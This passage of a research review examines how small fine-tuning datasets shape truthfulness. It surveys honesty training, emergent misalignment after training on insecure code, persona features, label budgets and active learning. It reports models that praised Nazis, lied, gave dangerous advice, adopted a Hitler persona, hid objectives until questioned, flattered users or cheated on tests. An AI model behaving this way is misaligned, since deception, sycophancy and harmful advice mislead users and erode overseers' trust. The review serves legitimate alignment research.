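But a model can become more truthful without becoming more honest. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to honesty, also made the models' answers about censored topics more accurate. Putting 16 of a model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions before a sensitive question in the prompt made the model much more truthful, but so did putting answers to random chat requests there. The model may censor itself less when its context is full of earlier conversations. Fine-tuning could likewise weaken the effect of the censorship training, whatever the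 examples contain.

That explanation is incomplete, because it implies that almost any fine-tuning data should help. When Casademunt and colleagues kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, the data did not make the models more honest, so the answers mattered too. They suggest that Alpaca's original answers may lead models to adopt non-Chinese values. A model could then describe the Tiananmen protests accurately because it had learned to answer like a Western assistant, rather than to be honest. That would not make it honest on subjects where Western assistants are mistaken or evasive. The honesty data still did better than Alpaca, so they probably had an additional effect.

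The most direct control is to train one model on true answers and another on false ones. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes such an experiment, in which models reasoned about whether a text's author was male or female and then answered. The final answer was true in some training sets and false in others, where it sometimes contradicted the reasoning before it. The researchers then tested the models on Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions. Training changed the models' responses to these questions in the same way whether the training answers were true or false.

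If the examples had selected honesty or dishonesty, training the model to give false answers should have made it less honest, but it didn't. This result doesn't carry over directly to the other datasets, because guessing an author's gender teaches little about honesty and a wrong guess need not be a lie. But if the researchers hadn't also trained a model on false answers, they could easily have mistaken the change for a gain in honesty. Neither the 52% in Anthropic's study nor the 73% on censored facts was compared with the result of training on the same conversations with dishonest replies.

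Casademunt and colleagues suggest that honesty training may also lead models to confess more often in general, including to replies that were honest. When they asked their honesty-trained models to judge replies by the original models, the smaller model judged slightly better than before training, but the larger one did not. A model that confesses more often in general would admit more of its lies without getting better at telling which of its replies were lies.

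The two explanations may each be right about different behaviour. The models in *Spilling the Beans* told the truth about their hidden objectives when questioned, but had pursued them until then. They had learned to be honest in interviews. If they had also learned to be honest in the rest of their behaviour, they would have told the user about the objectives before anyone asked.

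## What else can a small, narrow dataset teach by accident?

Researchers who trained models to be honest chose examples of honesty, but fine-tuning can also push a model toward an abstract trait that nobody labelled or wanted. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not warn them about the flaws.

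The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that it praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. The Decoder reported that, according to Owain Evans, one of the original authors, the model gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the unmodified GPT-4o never did. Models with this broad misalignment also had lower accuracy, 47.4%, on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

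Six thousand examples is more than most curated datasets contain, and models that saw only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. In a later experiment, though, 90 examples were enough to make a model adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Each was a harmless answer that matched a fact about him, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and the training data also included about 3,000 ordinary examples. No single answer identifies Hitler, but together they fit few other people. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler's 31% of the time if the question was formatted like the 90 examples.

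### The same code with a reason

Betley and colleagues used two controls. The first kept the same requests but used replies with secure code. The model did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the cause. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. This model did not become broadly misaligned either.

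The second control is more informative because both models learned to write the same replies. Betley and colleagues suggest that giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies bad intentions, but giving it to someone who asked for it does not. A false sentence could likewise teach a model different things depending on the question it answers. "Seven years of bad luck" is a false answer to "What happens if I break a mirror?" but a correct answer to "What is the superstition about broken mirrors?"

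Dubiński and colleagues found more misalignment in the second control than had been apparent. When they worded unrelated questions to resemble the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 trained on the control data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Including a legitimate reason had prevented most of the spread, but GPT-4.1 still showed some misalignment in contexts similar to the training data.

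### Features that resemble characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

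The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, steered the model along each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding one of these features to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned copy improved that copy's behavior.

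The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learned many characters in pretraining, including unpleasant ones. Strengthening an unpleasant character helps the model fit training examples of flawed code or bad advice, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

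Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. A model could therefore become less truthful without showing the more dramatic signs of misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written reply, but this training also caused broad misalignment. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

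*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers another explanation, which is that fine-tuning breaks the restraints developers have added, so the model reverts to its default behaviour. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also saw it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it.

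### Reversing the change

The misalignment was easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through insecure code on secure code instead. After about 120 correct examples (200 according to a summary elsewhere in the paper), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well. After the same number of training steps, 0.5% of answers were misaligned.

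Both remedies mostly stopped the trait from spreading, but examples from the original field, secure code, also corrected the habit of writing insecure code. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to do so than the one retrained on secure code.

Ordinary tests can also overstate the recovery. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and honest chat replies. The retrained model behaved well on ordinary questions and did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But when it was instructed in a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41% of them were misaligned.

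That is a small amount, but mixing good and bad data from the start left much more misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test and 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Someone who tested this model only with general questions would probably conclude that the good examples had outweighed the bad ones.

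### From wrong answers to dishonest ones

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether narrow bad data also affects honesty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either correct or faulty answers about code, maths and medicine, then ran parts of MASK, the benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. On the factual questions, the model's honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct maths answers and 34.3 after training on faulty ones. The scores for medicine were 55.1 and 38.0.

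If the model had merely learned false medical claims, MASK would not count them as lies, because the model would also give them when asked neutrally. The drop is therefore evidence of dishonesty rather than ignorance. However, training on faulty maths did not cause a drop on the disinformation part of MASK.

Hu and colleagues then mixed bad medical answers into Alpaca, the dataset of ordinary requests. With 1% bad data, or about 100 answers in a set of 10,000, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model and by more than 30% relative to a copy trained on Alpaca alone. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 8%. A caption in the paper puts the share of bad data needed for a drop of more than 20% at 5% instead of 1%, so the threshold is uncertain.

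A second benchmark, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer, gave less regular results. Llama deceived in 25.7% of cases after training on Alpaca alone, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30%, and 26.7% with 50%. Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment in GPT-4o until about a quarter of the health advice in its training data was incorrect. Honesty under pressure may be more fragile than other good behaviour, but the models and tests differ too much to be sure.

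Training a model to give false answers to one kind of question can also make it give misaligned answers to others. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers. The system prompt told it to get trivia wrong but to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. Even with that same prompt, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time. The rate was about 12% when GPT-4.1 itself, rather than another model, had written the training answers.

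### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Developers would like to know in advance how far such a trait will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on sycophantic answers about one subject and tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the results from different models and training settings fell close to a single line:

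Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the share of answers that show the trait on the training subject, p_out is the share on the other subject, and α and β are constants fitted to that pair. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that shows the trait in 50% of its answers on the training subject would show it in 31% of its answers on the other, and a model that shows it in 84% would show it in 54%.

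The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in 14 pairs of subjects. Predictions were less accurate for a model not used to fit the line, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model had learned in the first place.

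Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice. For spread from medicine to do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.37 when the team trained the last three layers and 0.63 when it trained the first three. Sycophancy, however, appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the team trained. This is a problem for truthfulness because a sycophantic model agrees with its user's mistakes. Training a model on legal answers that flatter the user could also make it flatter users who ask about money or medicine.

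The context of the training examples also matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins), 15 system prompts and two base models. For each model, they took the behaviour's rate under the training prompt and subtracted its average rate under other prompts. A large difference means that the model showed the behaviour mainly under the prompt it was trained with.

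Behaviour spread less the further the training prompt's activations were from those of the model's default persona, the assistant that answers when there is no special instruction. The correlation between this distance and the narrowness of the spread was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. When they then taught it to cheat on programming tests under the mentor prompt, the gap between that prompt and the others fell from 18.5 percentage points to almost nothing.

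This is better evidence than a correlation alone, though the team measured spread between system prompts, not between subjects. If the finding also holds for honesty, examples in which the ordinary assistant tells the truth should have a wider effect than examples in which a character like Professor Smith does.

### Is there one misaligned trait?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that narrow training produces a general evil persona. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and on three kinds of bad advice, then asked them 822 questions that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. The closer a question's activations in the original model were to those of the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 at the layer where it was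 strongest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before the narrow training could predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers.

When Li and colleagues changed only the format, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found that removing a direction linked to misalignment in one model did not always reduce misalignment in another. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing an insecure-code model's direction from the medical-advice model raised the rate to 15.3%.

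These results are compatible with a trait that is stronger in contexts resembling the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues found, but hard to reconcile with a single switch that makes a model evil everywhere. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that the model trained on code differed most from the others in both its behaviour and its active features.

Bad examples can push a model in different directions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples can lower a model's misalignment by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones are removed. A curator who deletes some of the bad answers in a dataset could therefore make the model more misaligned.

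A single score can also hide which traits have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

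where r is the share of answers that showed the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards. A rise from 50% to 75% gives a Δ of 0.5, because the model has moved halfway to the worst possible rate.

Deception rose more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets. Gemma-4-31B's average Δ was 0.079 across all eight behaviours but 0.425 for deception. The models' deception rates on these tests were already between 46% and 70%, so a Δ of 0.425 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

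Faulty maths data raised deception by 0.31 on average, yet the models' misalignment rate on the eight questions from the original study was 0.00. A developer who relied on those questions would have missed the change most relevant to honesty. The rate was also zero for insecure code, so the original effect depends heavily on the model and the training settings. The newest model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any dataset, possibly because the adapter reached only some of its components. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, so some of the differences between datasets may be due to chance.

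### Withholding what the model knows

The trait need not be malicious. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. In one set, a language model wrote the reactions from the viewpoint of someone who felt incapable. Another set covered the same events from the viewpoint of someone who felt capable, and four more expressed feeling worthless, worthy, unlovable or lovable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions in any set.

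The team then gave the models a multiple-choice questionnaire about other matters, such as how they explained events or coped with them. In all ten models, the share of answers matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from a starting level of 16.7%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this pattern.

The belief, which came from a few hundred remarks about late buses and similar events, also affected answers to factual questions. When "I don't know" was not an option, the incapable and capable versions of a model got about the same number right. When it was an option, the incapable version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions could answer.

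This would not lower a model's main TruthfulQA score, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. A test for malice would not detect it either, since these models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time. Someone who curates modest, careful answers to teach truthfulness could accidentally teach self-doubt and see the truthfulness score improve.

### Characters and concepts

These experiments count against the view that a small dataset can teach only style. The model became broadly misaligned when it was trained on flawed code that the user had not asked for, but mostly did not when the user had asked for it, even though the code had the same format. The results fit better with the broader claim that fine-tuning selects from what pretraining already taught, if it can select traits as well as formats.

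Truthfulness may not be as easy to select. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, malice, flattery and self-doubt may be unusually easy to select because pretraining text is full of characters who have them. A few examples of a villain's behaviour bring out the villain's other traits too. An abstract concept without a familiar character attached might need many more examples, or examples that distinguish it from other concepts that fit the same data.

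Honesty probably benefits from the same advantage, since pretraining text also contains many honest people. Accuracy may benefit too, since a careful scientist is also a familiar character and is right more often than an astrologer. There is some evidence for this. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Joshi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on true answers made a model more accurate on new questions.

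Strict truthfulness requires more than imitating a careful scientist. A model that does this will also repeat the mistakes that careful scientists made in its pretraining text, and no character in that text is reliably right where all the writers were wrong. Examples of true answers may therefore teach a model to imitate a well-informed, honest character rather than to be strictly truthful, because that character's answers are true on every question the curator thought to include.

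## How many labels are needed, and of what kind?

If a model is right only on the kinds of question a curator included, a few examples of each of many kinds should teach it more than many examples of one kind. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using linear probes that classify answers as correct or incorrect.

### A few examples of many kinds

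They first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone, using activations from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The probe was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA answers but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, barely better than guessing. Asking the model whether each answer was correct scored 63% on those eight datasets, so most of what the probe had learned was specific to TruthfulQA.

The team then collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, such as answering trivia questions, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, identifying which noun a pronoun refers to, and judging whether a film review is positive. The team trained probes on up to 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on the eight datasets from the other three types, which were short factual questions, summaries of news articles, and endings for short passages.

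On these unseen task types, average accuracy was 70.5% for a difference-of-means probe and 69.2% for logistic regression. Accuracy generally rose as the training data covered more task types.

The number of examples from each dataset hardly mattered. Probes trained on ten examples from each of the 41 datasets, 410 labels in total, did about as well as probes trained on 800 from each, which would be 32,800 labels. The 410-label probes also scored some 15 points higher than the TruthfulQA probe, which had up to 800 training labels from a single dataset.

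Fine-tuning the whole model to judge answers gained even more from varied training data. It did worse than a probe when the data covered only one type of task, but reached 77.7% on the unseen tasks when the data covered all 14 types.

It is less clear which concept the broad probes learned. A story ending counts as correct if it is plausible, and a summary if it matches the article, so the labels fit "good answer to this task" better than "true of the world". GPT-4 also wrote the false answers for several datasets, and a probe could learn to recognise its style. But the difference-of-means probe averaged 71.5% on the four test datasets that had their own false answers, so GPT-4's style can't explain the whole result. None of the test datasets was meant to separate truth from common belief.

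### Labels that the headline leaves out

The figure of 410 includes only the labels used to fit the final probe. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and the probe uses only a few of them. To choose these, Liu and colleagues fitted a preliminary probe to every head and scored it on 100 validation examples from each training dataset. They kept the best heads for each dataset, usually one or two. This step used 4,100 labels, ten times as many as the final fit.

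They also chose how many heads to keep and how many activations to read from each, using the test portions of the training datasets, which have up to 5,000 examples each, or as many as 205,000 in all. Since they were choosing between only six combinations, far fewer labels would probably have been enough.

Every probe in the comparison between ten and 800 examples relied on the validation labels, so the comparison doesn't show that 410 labels alone are enough. A simple calculation suggests that the extra labels mattered. Suppose all 1,024 heads were useless and each preliminary probe was guessing. With ten labels per dataset, a guessing probe gets all ten right with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so on average one useless head would get a perfect score. With 100 labels, a guessing probe gets 70 or more right only about once in 25,000 tries. The validation labels were therefore probably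 important for identifying useful heads, while fitting probes to those heads with ten training labels per dataset was an easier task. Pooling the ten labels from every dataset might also have identified good heads, but the team did not try this.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) had already described this kind of problem with counting labels in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They call few-shot learning "tuned" if the method learns from a few examples but uses many others to choose its settings, and "true" if it has only the few examples. They argue that researchers should compare a tuned method with one that trains on all the labels, including those used for validation.

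To see how much extra labels help, Perez and colleagues tested nine language models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on completing facts such as "The birthplace of Dante was". They had about 12 wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact, and every prompt included five solved examples. Researchers would normally pick the wording that scored best on a large held-out set, but Perez and colleagues picked it using only the five examples. For each wording, they put four examples in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the answer to the fifth, and repeated this until each example had been left out once.

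The wordings chosen this way were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. For most of the models, the chosen wording beat the average wording only about 56% of the time and had a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%. The largest model had the greatest risk, with a 5% chance of doing 40% worse.

These models date from 2020 or earlier, and current assistants are probably less sensitive to wording. For any method with settings to choose, the label count should still include the labels used to choose them. Li and colleagues, for example, used half of their 81 questions to choose settings for steering, and leaving those out of the count would have made the method appear to need half as many questions.

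The smallest number of labels reported in a paper may also apply to only some of its results. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, report that their method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They use it to steer models towards concepts such as Shakespearean English or dishonesty. But their best detector of made-up answers to questions, which was right 93.8% of the time, used more than 10,000 training examples. Steering also has a strength setting, and the right value varies with the concept and the model.

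### Cheap labels or careful ones

A curator with a fixed budget can buy a few careful labels or many unreliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared these options in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no judgements such as whether an answer to a question about a short passage is correct. They set a notional price of $1 for a careful label, which is always right, and 10 cents for a cheap label, which comes from a small language model and is often wrong. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B first on cheap labels and then on careful ones, trying different mixes at each budget and including validation labels in the cost.

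The best kind of label to buy depended on the budget. With up to about $64, buying only cheap labels worked best, because 64 careful labels were too few to train the model, while 640 cheap ones at least improved it somewhat. With roughly $256 to $512, a mix worked best, because the model had learned most of what it could from the cheap labels and the remaining money helped more when spent on careful ones. From about $1,024, careful labels alone were best.

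The table shows the average accuracy on three datasets with the best mix at each budget. Guessing would score 50%.

| Budget | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with two examples in the prompt | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 careful ones. At $1,025, cheap labels take up only about 4% of the budget. Returns diminish quickly, so a 16-fold increase in the budget, from $257 to $4,097, adds only ten points.

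Putting two solved examples before every question raised accuracy by up to five points. The quality of the labels on those two examples made little difference, although label quality mattered a great deal in the fine-tuning data. Mallen and Belrose think that the prompt makes the task more salient to the model. In that case, the examples mainly show what kind of judgement to make, and they can do that even if one of the answers is wrong.

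The prices are not fully realistic, because the budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels per task that the researchers used to fine-tune the small model before it produced the cheap labels. The best mix of cheap and careful labels also depends on price. When a cheap label cost 50 cents, the best way to spend $1,025 was to buy only careful labels.

A bigger difficulty for truthfulness is that cheap labels may share the same mistakes. If hurried labellers all believe that goldfish have a three-second memory, buying ten times as many labels from them only gives the model more examples that support the myth. Strong models sometimes become more accurate than the labels they learn from, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation, but a curator cannot count on this when the errors are systematic.

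### Larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment with models of different sizes on MMLU, the exam questions in 57 subjects. Neither 256 nor 1,024 careful labels reliably got Llama-3-8B to use what it knew, but the same numbers brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3-70B. GPT-4o-mini was 92% accurate after fine-tuning on ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts. (A caption in the paper gives the number as 16.)

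Ten examples cannot teach 57 subjects, so GPT-4o-mini must already have known the answers. It may hardly have needed the examples, since OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions as an assistant. The researchers also took its answer from its existing preference for "Yes" or "No", whereas the Llama models had to learn a new output. Mallen and Belrose seem right to call their results weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels.

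Newer work shows how much the number depends on the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. The model improved after only 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it barely improved until the dataset was large enough, then improved sharply. On most tasks, performance leveled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The model's score before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how many examples a task would need.

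The exceptions were MMLU and a collection of medical entrance exam questions, on which the model stayed below about 75% of human performance even with 10,000 examples. An 8-billion-parameter model probably lacks many of the facts these exams require, and labels on other questions don't supply them. Truthfulness covers at least as many subjects, so a model may score poorly after fine-tuning because it lacks knowledge rather than because it had too few labels.

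A flat learning curve shows only that more labels of the same kind have stopped helping. The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned mostly stopped improving on new kinds of lie after about 400 examples. This can happen because the model has learned everything the examples have in common, in which case the remedy would be different examples.

### Fifteen questions, and the luck of the draw

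A classifier with few parameters can be trained on few labels. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) applies the output layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after every layer instead of only after the last, which gives each candidate answer a series of scores. Logistic regression then predicts whether the answer is true from six features of the series, such as its average and slope. This classifier has only seven parameters to fit, compared with several thousand for a typical linear probe.

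Without the classifier, the model ranked a true answer first on 41% of TruthfulQA's questions. Sun trained classifiers on between 1 and 20 questions, drawing 50 random sets of each size. With a few questions, many sets improved the ranking, but a sizeable group made it much worse. With 15 or more questions, at least three quarters of the sets helped, and the median gain was about six percentage points. Fifteen questions provide about 100 labels, since each question has about seven labelled answers.

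A curator who labels only five questions has a single sample. A good result from it could easily be luck, and a bad one could lead a researcher to abandon a method that usually works. Repeating the test with different samples, as Sun did, requires many more labelled questions.

The classifier also transferred between datasets. Training on MMLU raised the TruthfulQA score by 9 points, nearly as much as the 11 points from training on TruthfulQA itself. MMLU's candidate answers are single letters, so the classifier cannot have learned from them to prefer answers that are long or begin with "No", which is good evidence that it learned something besides wording. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on TruthfulQA raised the MMLU score by 2 points, compared with 11 from training on MMLU. Sun does not explain the difference. MMLU's questions, which cover 57 subjects, may prepare a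 classifier for TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions better than the reverse.

### An abstract concept from marketing

Researchers have also measured a learning curve for another abstract concept, the customer need. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2026) taught a model to identify customer needs. In market research, a customer need is the benefit a customer wants, as distinct from an opinion or a product feature. For example, when a reviewer complained that a new toothbrush no longer had a 30-second timer, the analyst inferred a need to know how long to spend on each step of brushing. Customers rarely state their needs directly, and analysts train for some time to recognise them.

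The team fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open model based on Llama 2, on examples from professional studies of ten products, including hearing aids and snow-removal equipment. They then tested it on reviews of wood stain, which was not one of the ten. Experts judged statements drawn from 90 reviews in which analysts had found a customer need, without knowing where each statement came from. They accepted 92% of the fine-tuned model's statements as customer needs, compared with 81% of the analysts' and 33% of the original model's.

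Performance rose as the number of training examples increased from 75 to 600, then levelled off, although 1,549 were available. With 600 examples, drawing them from four products worked as well as drawing them from all ten, so more variety does not always help. But the ten sources were similar, since all were physical products and the needs all came from one firm with one set of conventions. Four products may already have covered everything that varied. The 41 datasets that Liu and colleagues used differed far more from one another.

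The fine-tuned model had learned to apply the concept without being able to explain it. When Timoshenko and colleagues asked why an analyst should look beyond the solution a customer suggests, the original model gave a sensible explanation. The fine-tuned one turned the question into a customer need, "Able to look beyond the specific solution a customer suggests". Given a famous line by Dickens about going to a better rest, it returned "a better rest". The examples had taught the model to convert almost any text into the required form. That is fine for market research, where someone has already chosen suitable text. A model that had learned truthfulness this way would make every reply look like a careful answer, even when it lacked the information to give one.

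Measuring the learning curve also required extra labels. Having experts rate every version of the model would have cost too much, so the team trained a classifier to imitate the experts' ratings and used it to score the versions. To provide those ratings, three experts each answered three questions about 450 statements, making 4,050 judgements in all. Performance may have levelled off at 600 partly because the classifier could no longer distinguish good statements from better ones.

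### Predicting how many labels a task needs

Measuring a learning curve requires collecting the labels that a curator hoped to do without. Je and Raffel therefore tried to predict the curve from 32 labelled examples. For each example, they calculated the gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. A few examples should be enough if the gradients point in similar directions, because each example then reinforces the others, but the task probably needs more if the gradients conflict. The prediction worked best when the 32 examples came from the 10% on which the model was least confident.

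They summarise a learning curve by a single number, A, the average share of the possible improvement that a model achieves across budgets of up to 5,000 examples. A value near 1 means that the model learns almost everything from the first few examples. From A they reconstruct the whole curve:

f(x) = x^((1 − A)/A)

Here x is the number of examples on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means 5,000 examples, and f(x) is the share of the possible improvement achieved. By this formula, reaching 90% of the possible improvement takes about 270 examples for a task with A = 0.8 and about 2,800 for a task with A = 0.4.

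Across the 30 tasks, the predicted A was off by 0.086 on average. When the target was 90% of human performance, labelling all 5,000 examples at the start would have wasted about 2,600 labels per task. Starting with the predicted number of labels wasted about 700 and required one extra training run on average. Adding labels step by step wasted none but required five extra runs.

The method would help someone plan a labelling budget, but it doesn't show whether the labels specify the right concept. If every true answer in a dataset begins with "No", the gradients may agree because they all push the model towards answers that begin with "No". The method would then predict that a few examples are enough, and the prediction would be correct on test questions with the same pattern. The method also failed on MMLU and the medical exam questions, because it assumes that the model can reach human performance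 within 5,000 examples.

### Letting the model choose what experts label

Curators can also reduce the number of labels by asking experts only about examples that are hard to classify. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes how Google used this kind of active learning to train models to recognise advertisements that break its safety policies. A language model first labels a large pool of examples, using only a prompt. Clustering then identifies groups of similar examples in which positive and negative labels overlap. Experts label these confusing cases, Google fine-tunes the model on the results, and the cycle repeats.

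After each round, Google compares the model's labels with the experts' using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose a model and an expert each flag 10% of advertisements. If they chose at random, they would agree 82% of the time, mostly on advertisements that neither flagged. Observed agreement of 91% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.5. Truth labels can be similarly imbalanced, for instance if a model already answers most questions correctly.

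*Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, a machine-written summary of Google's post, reports that the number of training examples fell from 100,000 to fewer than 500, while agreement between the model and experts improved by up to 65%. That is a 200-fold reduction, and the 10,000-fold figure in the headline is an upper limit. The expert labels were also of higher quality, so choosing better examples may not explain all of the improvement.

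Mallen and Belrose found a smaller benefit. They trained a model on cheap labels, then bought careful labels for the examples on which it was least certain. With a budget of $257, this gave 79% accuracy, compared with 77% when the examples were chosen at random, a gap within the margin of error. With the other budgets, the choice of examples made no difference.

This approach is particularly weak when the concept is truth, because it can miss a model's confident mistakes. If a model confidently labels "Goldfish have a three-second memory" and similar statements as true, the labels will not overlap and no expert will see the statements. Selecting uncertain cases helps to settle where a concept's boundary lies, but a popular myth can be far from the model's boundary. A curator who wants to correct confident mistakes has to look for them deliberately, as TruthfulQA did with its questions about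 misconceptions.

### Labels for checking the result

Someone also has to label the examples that test whether the training worked. If a model is right on a share p of n random test questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the 95% margin of error on its measured accuracy is about six percentage points with 100 questions and two with 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is wrong on fewer than 1% of questions takes about 300 correct answers in a row.

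These numbers apply to one kind of question. An average over EleutherAI's 28 datasets could easily have hidden the ones on which its lie-detecting probes ranked replies backwards. Testing 28 kinds of question with 100 examples each takes 2,800 labels, so checking a broad concept can require more labels than teaching it. The customer-needs model needed about 600 training examples, and the experts made 4,050 judgements to evaluate it and its competitors.

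The table gives typical numbers of labels for each purpose. They come from different models and tasks, so they are rough guides. The table includes labels used to choose settings where a study reports them.

| Purpose | Labels | Breadth tested | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a direction | 50 to 100 examples for one concept in the smallest studies; about 4,500 for the broad probe of Liu and colleagues, plus the labels for its last two settings | From one kind of example to 41 training datasets | The direction follows something that agrees with truth only in the training data |
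| Training a classifier | About 100 when there is little to fit, as in Sun's method; up to 5,000 when training changes the whole model, as in Je and Raffel's tasks | Mostly new examples of the same task | Accuracy levels off on familiar kinds of example and stays low on new ones |
| Changing behaviour | 80 texts for stated values; about 600 examples for customer needs; 770 to 10,000 conversations for honesty | New topics, products or situations | The model learns a format or a habit, such as confessing when asked |
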